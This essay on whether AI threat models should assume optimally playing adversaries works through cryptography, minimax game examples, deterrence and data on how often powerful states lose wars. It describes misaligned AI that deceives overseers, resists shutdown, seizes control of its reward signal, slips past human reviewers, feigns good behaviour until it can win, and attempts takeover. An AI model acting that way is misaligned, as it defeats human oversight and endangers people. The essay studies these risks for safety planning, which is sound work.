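# Should AI threat models assume adversaries play optimally, given how often dominant actors blunder?

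## Threat models, optimal play and the worst case

A threat model describes who might attack something, what they want, what they know and can do, and how well they make decisions. Engineers write threat models for bank logins and ciphers, military planners write them for missile sites, and researchers who study the dangers of AI now write them too. Because no defence stops everyone, a threat model records which opponents the designer had in mind, so that others can check whether those are the right ones.

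Many threat models, in AI and elsewhere, assume an opponent who finds the best available move. For example, they may assume that a hostile state will find the one gap in a laboratory's security, or that an AI system with its own aims will wait to act until nobody can stop it. Powerful states and firms often fall well short of that standard, and current AI systems also make mistakes, some of them silly, so it is fair to ask whether planners should keep the assumption. The question is difficult partly because people confuse the best that an opponent could do for itself with the worst that could happen to the defender. These are the same in some conflicts but call for opposite policies in others.

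### Four assumptions about the adversary

What a threat model includes varies by field. The definition in RFC 3552, the internet standards body's guidance for people writing its standards, covers only the attacker's capabilities, as quoted in *definitions?* (2019), a mailing list message. Researchers who try to fool image classifiers usually specify more. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of that work, lists the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, the term is broader still and covers a whole account of how the future might go. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits it into a development model of how advanced AI comes about and a risk model of how it leads to catastrophe.

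None of these definitions lists skill, meaning how well the attacker chooses among its available moves, as a separate item. Security researchers tend to assume that skill is at its maximum. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) start from an adversary who acts rationally toward a goal, given what she knows about a classifier (a program that sorts, say, spam from legitimate email) and how far she can tamper with its data. They then derive the optimal attack from those assumptions. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, frames the same step as an optimisation problem whose solution, given the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability, is the attack.

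A planner can set each of the four high or low without changing the others. For goals, NIST (2025), the American standards institute, sorts attackers on predictive AI systems by whether they want to make a system unavailable, corrupt its answers or extract private information. Biggio and colleagues add a scale that runs from attackers after one particular item to attackers who will take any error they can get. For resources, the IETF, the internet's standards body, published a threat model for OAuth, a protocol that lets one application use a person's account at another. It assumes an attacker who has unlimited resources and can read everything that passes between the application and the two servers it talks to, but who has no access to the line between those two servers. The OpenID Foundation (2025) assumes a stronger attacker in its own model for online logins because, it says, it wants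 a very high level of security.

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system under attack. A white-box attacker knows its training data, architecture and settings. A black-box attacker can at most send it queries and see the answers, and gray-box attackers fall somewhere between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical. The main reason it gives for studying white-box attacks is to test systems against "worst-case adversaries". Here "worst-case" describes what the attacker knows and leaves open how cleverly the attacker uses that knowledge, so a white-box attacker may still choose a poor attack.

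*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) points out that academic work tends to treat knowledge and capability as present or absent rather than as matters of degree. It argues that threat models should also include cost, since nobody pays for a defence that costs more than the damage it is likely to prevent. The object-recognition survey warns that its hypothetical attacker "may not have any bearing on attackers out there in the real world".

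Writers on AI risk have three kinds of adversary in mind. The first is a person who misuses an AI system, for instance to write malware. This person may have little money and expertise, but the system may supply some of the missing skill. The second is a rival state or firm, which has money, staff and perhaps spies, but also a great deal to lose. The third is a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, writes that "rogue AIs" could optimise flawed objectives, seek power, resist shutdown and deceive the people in charge of them. The most extreme version of this worry is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the world and humans cannot regain it.

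Computer security assumes an intelligent adversary. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an essay from an online reference work on alignment, acknowledges that an AI should not be an adversary at all "if everything goes right". But it calls that a large "if" and still recommends much of the security mindset, because the system may turn out to be smarter than its designers.

### Ciphers and parlour games

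The practice of assuming that the enemy knows a great deal is older than computers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, which became famous, was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By the system he meant the tables, code dictionaries or mechanical devices that an army uses to encipher its messages. The key, the short changeable setting that the correspondents share, stays secret. He reasoned that if many officers carry the code book, any engagement that one of them fights in may compromise it, even without treason.

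Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries wanted to plan for a weaker enemy. They argued that orders in the field matter for three or four hours, so a cipher that takes the enemy that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs thought this was plausible at first sight but wrong. The commander of a besieged town may send the relieving army information that stays valuable for much longer, and an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later message in the same key. Kerckhoffs also gave an example of overconfidence. During the Russo-Turkish war, the French war ministry received an enciphered dispatch on a Sunday when the head of the cipher office was away, and a staff officer, who was the minister's son, read it without the key in a few hours.

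Modern cryptographers keep the principle in a general form, which Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, states as the rule that security must lie only in the choice of keys, since every additional secret is one more thing that can leak. Claude Shannon's version, which engineers now call Shannon's maxim, appears in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) as the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon addressed the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system. He answered that if the enemy is unsure which of several ciphers is in use, that choice can be counted as part of the key. He also defended the assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because any system will be discovered eventually.

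Shannon's paper also varies its assumptions about the enemy separately. The part on theoretical secrecy assumes unlimited time and manpower, while the part on practical secrecy takes labour into account, so a cipher can be good simply because breaking it takes too much work. Shannon also noted that game theory makes the same kind of assumption, that the opponent "finds out" the strategy of play.

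The central result of that theory is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), a paper on parlour games. The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one side wins whatever the other loses. In every such game with finitely many moves, each side has an optimal way to play, provided that it may choose at random among its moves with fixed odds. One side can guarantee itself at least a certain average result, the other can keep it from averaging more, and neither can do better against good play. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann’s Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, traces the idea from this first proof to the completely different one that von Neumann gave in 1944, in the first coherent book on game theory.

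The military application followed quickly. *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value* (Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg, 1949), written at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, analyzes how to attack and defend a set of targets when both sides know each other's capacities but not each other's choices. RAND's J. D. Williams then wrote a popular introduction to game theory, *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954), which includes a problem where Blue can defend only one of two installations and Red can attack only one. The problem is small enough to solve by hand, but it raises most of the issues in the argument about optimal adversaries.

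### One guard, two sites

Suppose that a single guard can protect either site A, worth 10, or site B, worth 4. An attack on the unguarded site takes its whole value. An attack on the guarded site takes nothing. The defender's losses are then:

| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0 | 4 |
| Guard at B | 10 | 0 |

A guard who always stands at A can lose 4, because the attacker can go to B every time. A guard who always stands at B can lose 10. If the defender had to choose one post for good, A would be the cautious choice. But the defender can also let chance decide, night by night. Let p be the probability that the guard is at A. An attack on A then costs the defender 10(1 − p) on average, and an attack on B costs 4p. A higher p makes the first of these figures smaller and the second larger, so the worse of the two is as small as possible where they are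 equal:

10(1 − p) = 4p, which gives p = 10/14 = 5/7.

With those odds, the defender's expected loss is 20/7, about 2.86, whatever the attacker does. Game theorists call this the defender's maximin strategy because no other defence has a better worst case. Always guarding A risks a loss of 4, so the maximin strategy cuts the worst-case expected loss by more than a quarter.

The attacker can make the same calculation. By striking A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7, he guarantees himself an average of 20/7 wherever the guard stands. A competent attacker mostly strikes the less valuable site because the guard is usually at the other one. Williams found the same pattern in his version, where one installation is worth three times the other. Blue should guard the more valuable one at odds of three to one, and Red should attack the other at the same odds.

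Von Neumann's theorem is the statement that the two calculations always meet. Write X for the defender's odds, Y for the attacker's and A for the table of the defender's payoffs, which here are the losses with a minus sign. In the notation of MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem*,

max over X of min over Y of XᵀAY = min over Y of max over X of XᵀAY = v,

where v is the value of the game. For the guard, v is −20/7.

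The only secret the defence depends on is where the guard will be tonight. It doesn't help the attacker to know the odds of 5/7, to have watched the guard for a year or to have read the manual. Williams makes the same point about Blue, who can publish his odds as long as he hides each draw. The nightly draw plays the role of the key in Kerckhoffs's arrangement.

Now suppose the attacker plays less well, and strikes A nine times out of ten because he likes the bigger prize. The defender's best response, the action with the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other side, is to guard A every night. The expected loss falls to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, a seventh of what the maximin strategy allows. Experiments with human players have found that attackers do have habits of this kind. But an attacker who notices that the defender is always at A will switch to B, and then the defender loses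 4 every time.

Whether the best response beats the maximin guard depends on how likely the attacker is to notice it. If that probability is r, the expected loss from always guarding A is 0.4 + 3.6r, which is less than the maximin guard's 20/7 as long as r is below about 68 percent. That margin is fairly wide, so planning against the actual opponent is not obviously reckless. But to rely on it, the defender must know that the attacker strikes A 90 percent of the time and have a decent estimate of r, while the maximin guard requires neither.

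The drawback of the guarantee is that the maximin guard gains nothing from this attacker's mistakes. He loses 2.86 on average whether the attacker is a genius or always goes for the bigger prize. Williams remarks that this holds in two-by-two games that call for random play, but that in larger games the guard can gain from an attacker's mistakes. If a third site, C, worth 1 is added, the best odds remain 5/7 and 2/7, with C never guarded, since an attacker who goes there can take only 1. An attacker who strikes C gets less than the 2.86 he could have averaged elsewhere, and the defender benefits without having predicted the mistake.

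Williams acknowledged that one could devise many other rules for Blue "by attributing to the enemy various degrees of ignorance or stupidity". He called game theory conservative because it makes no such assumptions about the enemy.

### When optimal play is not the worst case

An optimal adversary always picks the action that best serves its own goal, given what it knows, while a worst-case adversary always picks the action that hurts the defender most, whether or not this serves its own goal. The two are the same in the guard's problem because the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, so the attacker's best move is also the most damaging one. Assuming optimal play is "safe" in zero-sum games like this one, in the sense that a defence that holds against an optimal attacker provably holds at least as well against one who makes mistakes.

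Most conflicts are not zero-sum. In deterrence, for example, a defender threatens retaliation severe enough to make attacking irrational. Suppose both sides get 0 if the rival holds back, but each loses 100 if it attacks, because the defender retaliates. An optimal adversary holds back. A worst-case adversary attacks because it wants to maximize the defender's loss, whatever happens to itself. A confused adversary may also attack, because its radar shows missiles that aren't there or its leader wrongly believes the defender is bluffing. If that happens in one crisis out of fifty, the defender loses an average of 2 per crisis, while a planner who assumes optimal play would predict no loss.

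So in this case, assuming optimal play is optimistic. It also misdirects spending. Making retaliation harsher, so that both sides lose 200, changes nothing for a rational rival who was already holding back, but it doubles the damage when a confused rival attacks. A telephone line between the two capitals may be the best purchase available against a confused rival, yet it has no value in a calculation that assumes a rational one.

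Planning for the worst case can lead to a worse result than necessary when the other side isn't hostile. In Williams's example, a couple, Sam and Gena, agree to meet outside a music hall on a winter evening. If Sam is early and Gena late, he drives around the block in the slush, which he scores at −1. If she is early and he is late, she stands in the cold, which he scores at −3. If they arrive together, early or late, the score is 0. Sam's maximin strategy is to come early three times out of four, at random, which guarantees him an average of −0.75. But Williams observes that Gena has no interest in minimising Sam's joy, so they can simply agree to come early and score 0.

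A misaligned AI could fall almost anywhere between Gena and the attacker at the two sites. Arbital discusses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the agent's makers would control the signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of it from them. According to Arbital, this would not be a malfunction, because the agent is designed to maximise a number. Such an agent does not aim to hurt anyone, so it would not do many of the cruel things a worst-case adversary would. But the agent and its makers can each gain control, whether of the reward signal or in general, only at the other's expense. The closer a conflict is to zero-sum, the less it matters whether a planner assumes an adversary pursuing its own goal or a worst-case one.

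### Blunders, bad luck and reasonable gambles

A blunder is a choice clearly worse than an available alternative, judged by what the actor knew or could readily have learned rather than by the result. Estimating how often an adversary blunders therefore takes more than counting its defeats.

In the guard example, the maximin strategy puts the guard at B on two nights out of seven. If the attacker strikes A on one of those nights and takes 10, the defender suffers the largest loss in the table through bad luck. Now suppose the defender has good evidence that the attacker usually strikes A, puts the guard there for a month, and loses 4 when the attacker switches to B. That gamble failed, but it was reasonable if the odds were as good as they looked beforehand. A defender who leaves the guard at A after the attacker has gone to B ten nights running, however, has blundered. So has one who posts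 the guard at B permanently with no reason to expect attacks there, even if the attacker happens to choose B and the site survives. History books seldom record blunders that succeed, so anyone who counts blunders by looking through famous defeats will miss some and will also mistake a fair amount of bad luck for blunders.

The same test applies to the attacker, and the result depends heavily on what he knows. If he has good reason to think the guard is at B, strikes A, and finds the guard at A, he has played well on poor information. An optimal adversary can fail this way repeatedly. The failure starts to look like a blunder only if he could have located the guard by glancing over the fence.

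Kerckhoffs repeats a clear example of a blunder from a dictionary of military history. In 1814 Napoleon wanted to bring his scattered garrisons back to the main army. The use of ciphers had lapsed in the confusion, so his staff sent the orders in plain French, and the enemy captured most of them. Any army can lose some couriers through bad luck, but sending the orders unencrypted was a blunder because ciphers were familiar and everyone knew the danger. Many cases are harder to judge, usually because we don't know what the actor "could readily have learned". Intelligence that looks decisive in an archive may have reached headquarters among hundreds of other reports, most of them wrong.

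## The arguments for assuming an optimal adversary

Blunders are hard to identify even in hindsight, which is one reason not to count on them in advance. Writers on AI risk have offered stronger reasons to plan against a capable opponent, but people often confuse them. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris tried to separate six: something may be optimising against you; most possible outcomes may be bad; a solution to the hardest version of a problem may carry over to easier ones; effort may do the most good in worlds that are worse than you expect; many individually unlikely failures may add up; and people who make plans tend to be too optimistic.

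Only one of these, being optimised against, requires an opponent, and the rest could also apply to a bridge or a space probe. Two more arguments, about chess engines and irreversible mistakes, come mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

### Something is searching for the flaw

Yudkowsky sets out the argument from search in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a philanthropist and a computer security professional. He imagines a computer that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it do something its designer never intended, only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad. A computer that received a billion random inputs a second for the age of the universe would receive fewer than 10²⁷ in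 total and almost certainly no bad ones, but an attacker who understands the computer may still find one.

The argument assumes that the system has a flaw, that something is selecting for the situations that trigger it, and that the selection is strong enough to find them. If all three hold, it doesn't help that the flaw is rare.

Arbital gives an example in which a builder locks a password checker in a fortress and proves that it can only answer yes or no. But the program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. A password of 20 lower-case letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, far too many to try. An attacker with a good clock can work out the password one letter at a time, testing at most 26 × 20 = 520 candidates, each of them many times to average out the noise. This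 attacker is competent rather than optimal, since she uses a textbook technique and would still get the password if she wasted half her measurements.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to make fewer assumptions. A programmer with what he calls ordinary paranoia hides the password file, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. A programmer with a security mindset stores only a one-way hash, a scrambled version that the computer can check a guess against but cannot turn back into the password, so security no longer depends on keeping the file secret. MIRI applies the same reasoning to AI. When someone told Yudkowsky that an AI was unlikely to improve itself very quickly overnight, he replied that a designer shouldn't have to guess, and that the system should pause after a set amount of improvement, however fast it comes. Designers could treat an adversary's error rate the same way, by building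 systems whose security doesn't depend on it.

The objection is that some processes could produce a disaster without aiming for one. Shlegeris distinguishes accidental harm from harm that an adversary seeks out, which alignment researchers tend to confuse. If ten clever people review a misaligned AI's proposals, the AI will probably think of something harmful that they miss. Suppose there are a hundred ways to get past the reviewers and they learn to spot ninety. That would cut the risk of accidental harm by about 90 percent, but it would achieve almost nothing against an AI that can find any of the other ten.

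Training is different because the procedure developers use, stochastic gradient descent, "isn't trying to kill you", as Shlegeris puts it. It adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps to improve its score. If half of the models it might produce were aligned, there would be a 50 percent chance of getting an aligned one. The risk therefore depends on how common bad models are, not just on whether one exists.

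One reply is that bad models may be very common. Shlegeris cites *Risks from Learned Optimization*, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue that training can produce a deceptive model in more ways than it can produce a robustly aligned one. They may be right, but this is a claim about frequencies, so evidence about how often such models arise can count against it.

Another reply is that training does search for high scores. According to Arbital, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI with the goal of compressing its sensory data better would take up science and art. But it could do much better by building devices that encrypt an endless string of zeros, which looks like random noise, and then reveal the key, so that the whole stream compresses to almost nothing. Strong optimisation tends to find flaws like this, however rare, because exploiting them raises the score.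 It does not favour a hidden hostile aim that makes no difference to the score. The argument from search is therefore strong for misaligned AIs that are already running and for badly chosen goals, but weaker for the claim that training will produce a hostile AI.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Most people who play chess against a modern engine cannot predict its next move but can predict that they will lose. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), extends this to AI systems that act in the world, arguing that as they get smarter, their actions become harder to predict but it becomes easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

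Yudkowsky had made the point earlier, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), using the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To predict this, he must know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. The argument about AI likewise assumes that the system has a goal we can identify and is able to overcome the obstacles in its way.

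The analogy also affects how to interpret an apparent blunder. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, with an imaginary RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would have given Deep Blue's possible moves. You would predict the two programs' next moves in the same way, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a mistake if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, you have probably missed something.

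How far to trust this inference depends on the opponent's record. Suppose an engine makes a good move that looks bad to you once in twenty moves, and a blunder you could recognise once in a thousand. When one of its moves looks bad, the odds are fifty to one that it is good. If a general instead makes a recognisable blunder once in twenty decisions, and a good decision that looks bad once in a thousand, the odds are fifty to one that a decision that looks bad is a blunder.

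None of this requires perfect play. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient, relative to you, if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict. A superintelligence wouldn't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you shouldn't expect to know that its estimate is 10 percent too high, since it could make the same correction itself. Even the best chess engines are not optimal. In *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a chess player describes working on a puzzle with others for hours, only for the engine to mark their answer wrong. They played through the engine's own line and found that it led to a draw. The engine had counted its extra pawns but failed to recognise a fortress, a set-up that the stronger side cannot break through. Engines with this weakness still beat every human in an ordinary game.

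The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks chess is a poor model for the world. In his review of the book, Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he points out that both players see the whole board, that the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead, and that the two sides start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A chess program can also practise against itself as often as its makers can afford, while a general or a biologist has to learn from slow, expensive experience in the real world. A rogue AI would also start with far fewer resources than the governments it opposed. Lee adds that a human who doesn't want to lose to a chess engine can run a second copy and play the moves it suggests.

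Some of these objections have partial answers. Even a superintelligence couldn't reliably predict the details of a chaotic system far ahead, but AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* notes that the system's statistics are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than we can. As for the second copy, Arbital warns that people who plan to set AIs against each other tend to imagine the AIs giving up, when they might find a way to cooperate. The difference in starting resources is harder to answer. The friend gets you to the airport because there is a road and he has a car. Nobody knows how much extra intelligence would make up for starting without an army, factories or legal authority, and chess is no guide because both sides start with the same pieces.

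### No second try

The argument from irreversibility is that defenders shouldn't rely on the enemy's mistakes, because a plan that does so fails the first time the enemy doesn't make one, and an AI takeover cannot be undone. After most other failures, defenders can repair the damage and improve the plan.

An adversary can be far from optimal and still win if it, or others like it, can keep trying. A shop can live with a burglar who succeeds one time in ten, because it can replace the stock and change the locks. But suppose that misaligned AIs bungle nine takeover attempts out of ten, that the attempts are independent, and that a single success is final. The chance of surviving seven attempts is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. If the AIs bungle 99 attempts in a hundred, the chance of survival falls to about 50 percent after 69 attempts.

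Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes a similar point about the "first critical try", though he says he doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the phrase more precisely, tying it to the first moment, if one comes, when AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

Carlsmith also offers two objections. First, before that moment people can learn from failures that don't destroy them, for instance by catching an AI that attempts a takeover. If they do learn, the attempts are no longer independent, and the arithmetic above is too pessimistic. Second, people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, generally by practising in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one.

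The main disagreement is over whether AI offers such settings. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes a gap between failures you can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Gradual progress doesn't remove the gap, because lessons from weaker systems must still hold for systems strong enough to win. An AI that could not win today has a reason to behave well for now, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do later.

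An AI attacker might also have to carry out a complicated plan without a rehearsal, because a failed attempt would show its developers what to look for. Irreversibility makes it more dangerous to misjudge the attacker, but it isn't evidence of how often the attacker errs. The defender can still benefit from those errors. If everything else in a plan fails, a one-in-three chance of surviving through luck is worth having, as long as nobody weakened the rest of the plan to get it.

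### Preparing for the hardest case

Cryptographers ask how two people can communicate privately when an eavesdropper reads every message. Shlegeris writes that they can do this while agreeing that nobody is spying on most messages, since a method that works under constant surveillance also works without it. Similarly, alignment researchers who work on relaxed adversarial training, a way of training a model against situations in which it might misbehave, assume that they have no tools for reading the model's internal workings. They expect to have some, but want a method that doesn't depend on them.

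*AI Neorealism* describes a more elaborate version. It assumes an arbitrarily powerful model that may be misaligned, instead of listing every way AI could go wrong. It also assumes that the designers can hide facts about the world from the model. It then looks for guarantees that would still hold, such as a very high probability that the system shuts down within a set time.

This argument works only if the hardest case has a solution. Arbital doubts that it does if the adversary is a superintelligence, and compares the gap in ability to that between a mouse and a human. It says that a security professional asked to build an operating system that nobody can hack for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, should answer "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." Arbital therefore argues that the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to harm anyone, and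 proposes testing a design by asking whether the AI would hurt us if it knew everything and could do anything. Assuming extreme ability in this way is mainly useful for rejecting designs, and gives little help to someone who already has an AI that may be unsafe and must decide how to guard it.

The argument also assumes that any defense good enough to stop an optimal adversary will stop weaker ones. A lock that stops an expert burglar stops a clumsy one, and in zero-sum games the minimax theorem makes this exact. But the assumption fails in deterrence, where a confused rival may attack despite a threat of retaliation that would deter an optimal one.

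A planner might try to fix this by preparing for the worst case instead, but that can go wrong too. Suppose two rival states have AI weapons that favour whoever attacks first. Each can wait or strike, and our own results are:

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| We wait | 0 | −100 |
| We strike | −20 | −60 |

The rival faces the same choice and the same possible losses as we do. We could lose 100 by waiting and at most 60 by striking, so a planner who looks only at the worst case strikes. If both sides reason this way, each loses 60, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited. Let p be the probability that the rival strikes. The average loss is 100p from waiting and 20 + 40p from striking, so striking makes sense only if p is above one third. *AI Neorealism* includes a similar danger among its routes to catastrophe: militaries whose AI systems cannot make credible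 promises to one another may end up striking first. Assuming the worst about a rival's intentions also works in easier cases only if the precaution itself doesn't make the rival more dangerous, which is usually true of encryption but not of a first strike.

### Where effort does the most good

Shlegeris also gives a reason to prepare for bad worlds that has nothing to do with whether they are likely. Suppose the chance that humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI safely follows a logistic curve,

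P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where a is the amount of progress on alignment and d is the difficulty of the problem. The slope of this curve is P(1 − P), so a little extra progress helps most when the odds are even. At P = 50 percent the slope is 0.25. At 1 percent or 99 percent it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore work on scenarios worse than the one they expect, where the outcome is still in doubt.

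The likelihood of each world still matters. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that we are in a world where the risk of disaster is 1 percent, and a 5 percent chance that we are in one where it is 50 percent. A bit of progress is then worth 0.95 × 0.0099, or about 0.009, in the safe world and 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.013, in the dangerous one. Progress in the dangerous world is worth somewhat more, but if the chance of that world were only 3 percent, progress in the safe world would be worth more. The calculation assumes that the same work makes equal progress in both worlds and that nobody else is already doing it.

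For pessimists, the argument supports the opposite conclusion. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that a co-founder of MIRI announced on April Fool's Day 2022, ostensibly as a joke, that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem. By the logic of the curve, anyone who really believes this should work on worlds that are better than expected, perhaps including those where the AI makes mistakes. Shlegeris finds the same logic in Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to the 2017 dialogue. In the sequel, the security professional thinks a careless project is so unlikely to succeed that small improvements to it aren't worth her time.

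### Probability and cost

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier did much to popularise the security mindset. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening an ant farm with a friend and finding a card for ordering the ants by post. His friend was surprised that ants could be posted, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. But in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) attacked the habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and acting as if it were certain.

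He complained that this ignores the benefits of acting and the probability of harm, and that it requires proof that a disaster is impossible, which nobody can give. It also makes ignorance a reason to act, and can lead to dangerous escalation. And it can support either side of any question. For example, someone could oppose a nuclear plant because it might melt down, or support it because the power might run out without it.

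That last complaint applies to AI. A government has a reason to race ahead if it assumes a rival state will make the best possible use of advanced AI, and a reason to stop if it assumes its own AI will be a perfect schemer. If it makes both assumptions, it can't decide between racing and stopping without some idea of how likely each danger is.

The best reply to Schneier is that a planner can assume a skilled attacker without assuming that an attack is certain. The expected loss is the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the damage. Assuming optimal play raises only the probability of success. A laboratory that sees a 2 percent chance of a foreign intelligence service trying to steal its model this year can assume that any attempt will succeed unless it improves its security, then compare 2 percent of the damage with the cost of the improvement. Shlegeris's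 argument about adding up small risks also relies on probabilities. He doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join the people who label an AI's training data and poison it, but he thinks there may be a hundred scenarios as plausible as that one. If each had a 1 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63 percent.

This reply works best when precautions take little effort, as with hashing a password, and is weaker when they are expensive. One commenter on Arbital's essay argues that in AI the choice is often between two ways of failing. Some safety proposals would make AI systems a hundred times as expensive to run, so developers would presumably ignore them. The commenter would fix problems like that before turning to flaws that only a security mindset would find. Arbital accepts that the strict approach isn't always worth the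 money, since it suits the software that controls a nuclear reactor but not a word processor. Both sides accept that cost matters, but they disagree about how AI resembles a reactor and how soon it will.

### Believing and choosing

Mary Phuong suggested dividing Shlegeris's list into two questions: when you should believe that things will go badly, and when you should concentrate on the cases where they do, regardless of how common you think they are.

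The arguments from search and from chess concern what to believe about the adversary, so evidence of its blunders can count against them, but only if the blunders are of the right kind. For example, a burglar who trips over the furniture may still find the unlocked window. These arguments also cover fewer adversaries than people sometimes suppose. Arbital denies that corporations are efficient in its sense of the word, and notes that a company's share price often jumps when the company drops a policy that many investors had long known was a mistake.

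The other arguments are about what to work on. An engineer can believe that the actual enemy is rather stupid and still prepare for the hardest case, or refuse to rely on the enemy making a mistake when the loss would be permanent. Evidence that the enemy is stupid doesn't refute her reasoning, although it may change how much she should devote to the precaution.

None of these arguments shows that an adversary will play optimally. The chess argument comes closest, but even it requires only that we can't foresee the opponent's mistakes. In the discussion below Arbital's essay on efficiency, a commenter observes that very few arguments about superintelligence depend even on this weaker property, since a system that is smarter than people in some ways could be dangerous enough. The reply defends efficiency as an important idea but concedes that it is often "overpowered as an assumption for the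 conclusion being offered".

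## How often powerful states and firms blunder

States and large companies have left the longest record for checking whether real adversaries choose well. Measuring how often they blunder requires counting their sound decisions too, which lists of famous disasters leave out. Researchers have counted failures in wars, military interventions, company takeovers and American football. Most of them counted defeats or losses, but a defeat is a blunder only if the loser had a clearly better option that it knew about or could readily have found.

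### Wars against weaker opponents

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, and halved the stronger side's figure before comparing the two sides, since great powers have commitments elsewhere. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of these wars and lost the rest. Its win rate fell from 88 percent between 1800 and 1849 to 49 percent between 1950 and 1999.

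Some of those losses were stalemates or unfinished wars, which Arreguín-Toft (2001) counted as losses for the stronger side in an earlier article with the same title. He explained the pattern by comparing the two sides' strategies. Direct strategies aim to destroy the enemy's forces, while indirect ones, such as guerrilla warfare, aim to break its will. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76 percent of the time. When they used opposite approaches, as when a conventional army fought guerrillas, the weaker side won 63 percent of the time. Arreguín-Toft reasons that a mismatch lets the weaker side avoid battles it would lose and prolong the war until the stronger side's public or elite wants to stop fighting.

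Patricia Sullivan, another political scientist, asked whether major powers achieved what they were fighting for. According to *Power play*, a University of Georgia article about her work, she studied all 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker adversary. She placed their aims on a scale from brute force to coercion. Toppling a government can be done by force alone, while a coercive aim, such as getting a population to cooperate, depends on the population deciding to comply.

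Major powers' military interventions have succeeded more often when force alone could achieve the aim than when the target had to comply. According to a summary of Sullivan's 2008 article on the Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* page, interventions of the first kind lasted 15 months on average and succeeded 75 percent of the time. Those of the second kind lasted 36 months on average, and the major power attained its main political objective in fewer than half. Sullivan and Michael Koch later compared the results of 126 wars with their original aims. According to World Politics Review's *Under the Influence*, wars to overthrow a government or defend an ally nearly always succeeded, but fewer than a third of those meant to impose a political outcome did.

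Sullivan blames uncertainty about costs, because a general staff can count an enemy's tanks more easily than it can judge how much suffering the enemy will put up with. A government that guesses wrong may have had poor information. Sullivan's model gives the Soviet Union a 7 percent chance of success in Afghanistan, but it draws on wars that hadn't happened when Soviet troops went in. A leader who expects a quick result from a coercive war today has less of an excuse, because the results of those earlier wars are now public.

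### Takeovers

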